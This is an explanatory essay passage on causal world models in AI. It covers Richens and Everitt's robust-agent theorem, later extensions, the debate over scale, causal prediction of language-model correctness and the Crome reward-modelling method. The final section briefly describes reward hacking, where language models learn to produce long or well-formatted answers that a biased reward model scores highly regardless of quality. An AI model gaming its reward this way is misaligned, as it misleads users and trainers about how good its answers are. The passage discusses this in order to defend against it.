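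### Recovering a model from a doctor's choices

Richens and Everitt illustrate the argument with a doctor who decides whether to give pain relief to patients whose diseases nobody can observe directly. In a simpler version, a drug improves a patient's condition by 3 points if they have disease Y and worsens it by 1 point if they don't. An observer wants to know whether disease X causes Y.

Let p = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). If every patient has X, the drug is worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 points on average, so a good doctor prescribes it when p is above 1/4. That one choice says little about p. The observer therefore considers a mixture in which all patients have X, but a random share 1 − q of them also receive a cure for Y. The drug is now worth

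q(4p − 1) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1,

and the doctor starts to prescribe it at q = 1/(4p). If the switch happens at q = 0.5, then p = 0.5.

Suppose similar tests give a probability of Y of 0.1 when nobody has X, and 0.2 when nobody intervenes on X. (For probabilities below 1/4, the mixture has to add cases of Y instead of curing them.) X must cause Y, because changing X changes the probability of Y. If a share r of patients normally have X, then 0.5r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.2, so r = 0.25. The observer has now learned the graph X → Y and both mechanisms from the prescriptions alone. The general proof works the same way, starting with the variables that directly affect the utility and moving back to their causes.

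A doctor whose regret can be as high as δ may choose wrongly whenever the drug's value is within δ of zero, and so may switch too early or too late. The estimate of p can then fall anywhere between p/(1 + δ) and p/(1 − δ).

| Maximum regret δ, in points | Possible estimates when p = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.490 to 0.510 |
| 0.1 | 0.455 to 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 0.417 to 0.625 |

Richens and Everitt prove in general that, for small δ, the error grows roughly in proportion to regret. As regret increases, weak causal effects are the first to become undetectable. If X raised the probability of Y only from 0.45 to 0.5, the ranges at δ = 0.1 would overlap and the observer couldn't tell whether X mattered. The method leaves out any arrow it can't confirm, so it adds no false ones. In 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables, it recovered the graph far better than guessing, even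 from agents with fairly high regret.

Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret, and their regret grows in proportion to the model's error.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not support using only causes as inputs. In the earlier example with a risk factor and a test result, someone who knew the test's new sensitivity could use both inputs, adjust their weights when the test changes, and predict at least as well as the causal predictor. Causal knowledge is useful here because it shows how to adjust the weights.

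The theorem also does not show that the agent contains an explicit causal model. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to one. The doctor could make every choice in the tests above using a table of three switch points, at about 0.5, 0.83 and 0.94, although no part of the table represents disease X or an arrow in the causal graph. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, likewise notes that the theorem does not establish how, or whether, the agent represents the model.

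The online commentary *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls the term "world model" misleading for this reason. It adds that the recovered model depends on which variables the observer chooses. An observer could ask the same person about sodium intake and blood pressure, or about dietary habits and life expectancy, and recover a different graph each time. Either graph may not match the concepts the person uses.

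Robustness to a few shifts implies much less causal knowledge. Someone who watched the doctor only when all patients had X could learn p, but not whether X causes Y. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer shifts to have learned some causal knowledge, though not the full model. A classifier that stays accurate with a new scanner and in a new hospital has handled only a tiny fraction of the shifts the theorem requires.

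The commentary also objects that real agents have to detect changes through their senses, whereas these agents know the intervention in advance. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting without this information is harder, so an agent that does it must have learned at least as much. The reply is correct, but few agents may be able to adapt without being told the intervention, and attackers don't announce theirs. A doctor with no information about the patients, for example, would have to make the same choice whether everyone had Y or nobody did, and would have high regret in one of the two cases.

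### Later extensions

Several results relax these assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a factory robot that moves around and handles tools.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) considers many goals in one environment instead of many shifts. An agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how likely each action is to lead to each new state. An agent that only looks one step ahead can choose optimally without learning these probabilities.

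Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires low regret only on average and allows random choices. The agent bets on whether an action will lead to a particular state more than k times in n attempts, for every k from 0 to n. If δ̄ is the average share of the best success rate that the agent loses, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c + O(1/n),

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), and γ is any number between 0 and 1/2. With γ = 1/4, n = 10,000 and δ̄ = 0.02, the first two terms add up to about 0.047. Nayebi also shows that even a perfect agent's choices do not generally determine counterfactuals. This is the same limit that applied to the two models of a patient's scan on an old and a new scanner.

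*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that the agent knows which environment it is in. The agent sees only its own history, so any information about the environment has to be in its memory.

Recovering a model from a real system would still be difficult. Levine says it is an open problem how many observations the method needs when each one shows a single action instead of the exact policy. The observer also has to know the agent's goal, because many combinations of goal and causal model can fit the same behaviour.

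### Can scale replace causal methods?

None of these theorems requires a causal training method. If a large network trained in the ordinary way had low regret under all the interventions, it would have learned the causal information too. Researchers disagree about whether more parameters and more varied data can make regret that low.

The first argument against relying on scale is that more data from the same sources does not correct errors caused by a hidden confounder. In the example of cows and grass, P(cow | grass) was 0.74 when half the photographs came from farms and 0.5 when a tenth did. A model whose only input is whether there is grass, trained on equal numbers of photographs from both collections, would estimate this probability at about 0.68, which is wrong for both.

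Supporters of scale reply that large models learn from much more than grass. A photograph or a text often contains clues about its setting, and a deep network can infer the hidden variable from them. Written sources also describe experiments and explain causes, and people learn most of their science from such sources. Supporters also argue that the true causal structure summarises varied data more compactly than a collection of spurious patterns, so larger models should tend towards it.

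Sceptics answer that passively collected data can't confirm that a model has inferred the right hidden variable. Further training in a new environment may replace one spurious correlation with another. Richens and Everitt's result supports part of this concern, because no agent can learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. If a label causes its features, for instance, labelled data from one environment don't generally show that the causation runs in that direction. Unlabelled data from new environments can show this, so adding environments may help more than adding data from the same one.

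Some evidence favours scale. In DomainBed, a larger network and careful tuning improved accuracy more than methods designed for invariance did. Richens and Everitt cite a GPT model that was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers changed that representation, the model's predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution.

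The sceptical argument is also mainly about models that learn from fixed data. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives a score, so its training includes some consequences of its own actions. Levine reports that by May 2026, AI systems could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person sixteen hours, compared with tasks of a few seconds in 2019. Spurious correlations clearly haven't prevented that progress, but success on software tasks doesn't show how much the models still rely on such correlations, or whether the models would have low regret under the theorem's interventions.

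### Predicting when a language model will be right

Interventions are much easier in a language model than in a hospital, because researchers can change any number inside the network and run it again. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses such interventions to predict whether a model's answer is correct. Its causal model describes the network's own computation, not the outside world.

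One of their five tasks uses sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research found that the model computes whether the answer is the first or second name. Huang and colleagues locate the internal features that carry this information by copying them from one sentence to another and checking that the answer changes as expected.

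Their main method, counterfactual simulation, copies these features from a new sentence into sentences that the model already completes correctly. If the answer in the new sentence is the second name, the model should also give the second name in the altered runs. The more often it does, the higher the estimated probability that its original answer is correct.

They tested this against two kinds of baseline, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by 2026 standards. The first kind uses the probability the model assigns to its answer. The second is a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise correct answers from internal features that were chosen without regard to their causal role. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 for guessing).

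| Task and change to the input | Best confidence score | Probe on end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price comparison, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Completing names, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
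| Following an instruction, rephrased prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method under eight of the ten changes tested, and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. The price task shows why familiar inputs are a poor test. Before the currency format changed, the probe on the end of the prompt scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907, but counterfactual simulation scored higher after the change.

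The advantage comes partly from the features and partly from the method. A fairer test of the features uses the same kind of probe on both the causal features and the end of the prompt. Across the ten changes, the probe on causal features averaged 0.78 and the probe on the end of the prompt averaged 0.71. Almost all of this difference came from the tasks on names, facts and prices. The two probes scored about the same on the exam questions and the instruction task.

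This pattern fits the causal explanation, because researchers knew less about how the network solves the last two tasks. The exam questions range from law to algebra and share little except their multiple-choice format. On unaltered exam questions, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. Counterfactual simulation therefore depends on a good account of the network's computation, and it has to run the network several times for each answer.

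### Training reward models on rewritten answers

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns to score answers from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. Preferred answers may tend to be longer or better formatted, so the reward model can learn to reward length or formatting regardless of quality. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well.

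*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method meant to prevent this. In its causal graph, the true quality of an answer depends only on the question and on causal attributes such as factual accuracy and relevance. Other attributes may correlate with quality in the training data, but Crome doesn't need a list of them.

Crome creates two kinds of additional training pair:

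- **Causal pairs.** A language model names the causal attributes and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
- **Neutral pairs.** Two answers appear under an unrelated question, with a label that says they are equally good. The reward model learns to give each a 50% chance of being preferred.

The neutral pairs are necessary because rewriting an answer changes more than the intended attribute. A clearer answer may also be longer, for example, so the causal pairs alone could teach the reward model to prefer longer answers. When the same answers are paired with an unrelated question, neither is relevant, so the difference in length should no longer affect the score. Crome therefore never edits a spurious attribute directly. It keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong.

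Crome improved average accuracy over standard baselines by up to 5.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models choose the better answer. The largest gains were 13.18% on safety and 7.19% on reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues also had reward models choose the best of N answers from a language model. This test gets harder as N grows, because a larger set is more likely to include an answer with some rare feature that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Crome did better than the baselines across the values of N they tried, on RewardBench, on a safety test and on a set of mathematics problems.

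The gains on rare features support the idea that training on causal attributes can reduce reliance on spurious ones that nobody has identified. The overall improvement is weaker evidence for the causal graph, because it could also come from the many new training examples that a capable language model supplied. Crome also relies on that language model to identify what makes an answer good. If the language model confused a confident tone with accuracy, the reward model would learn the same error from the causal pairs.
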